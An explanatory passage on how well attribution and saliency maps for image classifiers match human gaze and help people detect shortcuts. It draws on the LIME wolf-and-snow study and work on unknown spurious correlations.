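Eye tracking provides a reference without anyone having to draw a box. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) measured how closely attribution maps matched where people looked in bird photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of faces. The maps, none of which were made by sliding a patch over the image, came from Grad-CAM and two related methods for convolutional networks, and from versions of LRP for vision transformers and for Vision Mamba, which processes patches as a sequence without the usual attention mechanism.

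The convolutional networks' maps were fairly diffuse and correlated well with gaze in general settings, while the transformers' maps often concentrated on small details. Vision Mamba did well on medical images, but on natural images its maps could overlap almost perfectly with gaze by one measure and show almost no correlation by another. Each kind of network had its own mapping method, so differences between the maps could come from the networks or from the methods.

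Gaze shows what attracts a person's attention, so these results measure how closely the maps match human gaze and the objects people look at. They can't show whether a map reflects the classifier. If a network identifies a bird by the branch it sits on, an accurate map should differ from human gaze.

### Whether people find the shortcut

The best-known study of whether such maps help people is in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

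| | Before seeing LIME maps | After seeing LIME maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps clearly helped, but this was an easy case. Snow is visible, has a name and covers a definite part of the picture, and nearly half the students had thought of it without a map. The study also had no control group that looked at the same photographs twice without maps, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time to think.

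A shortcut that nobody suspects is much harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted signals in training images and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The explanations they tested, which included gradient-based attribution maps, were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user didn't know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Some attribution maps also wrongly indicated that a network relied on a planted signal.

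Occlusion maps, which that study did not examine, have a similar problem with a blurred background, because covering one patch leaves the rest of the blur in place. The viewer also has to interpret the map. A bright area around a wolf's feet could mean that the classifier is responding to snow, the paws or the shadow between them, and a viewer who has never thought of snow may settle on the paws. Once someone suspects snow, they can test it more directly than with another map by putting huskies on a snowy background and counting how many the classifier labels as wolves.
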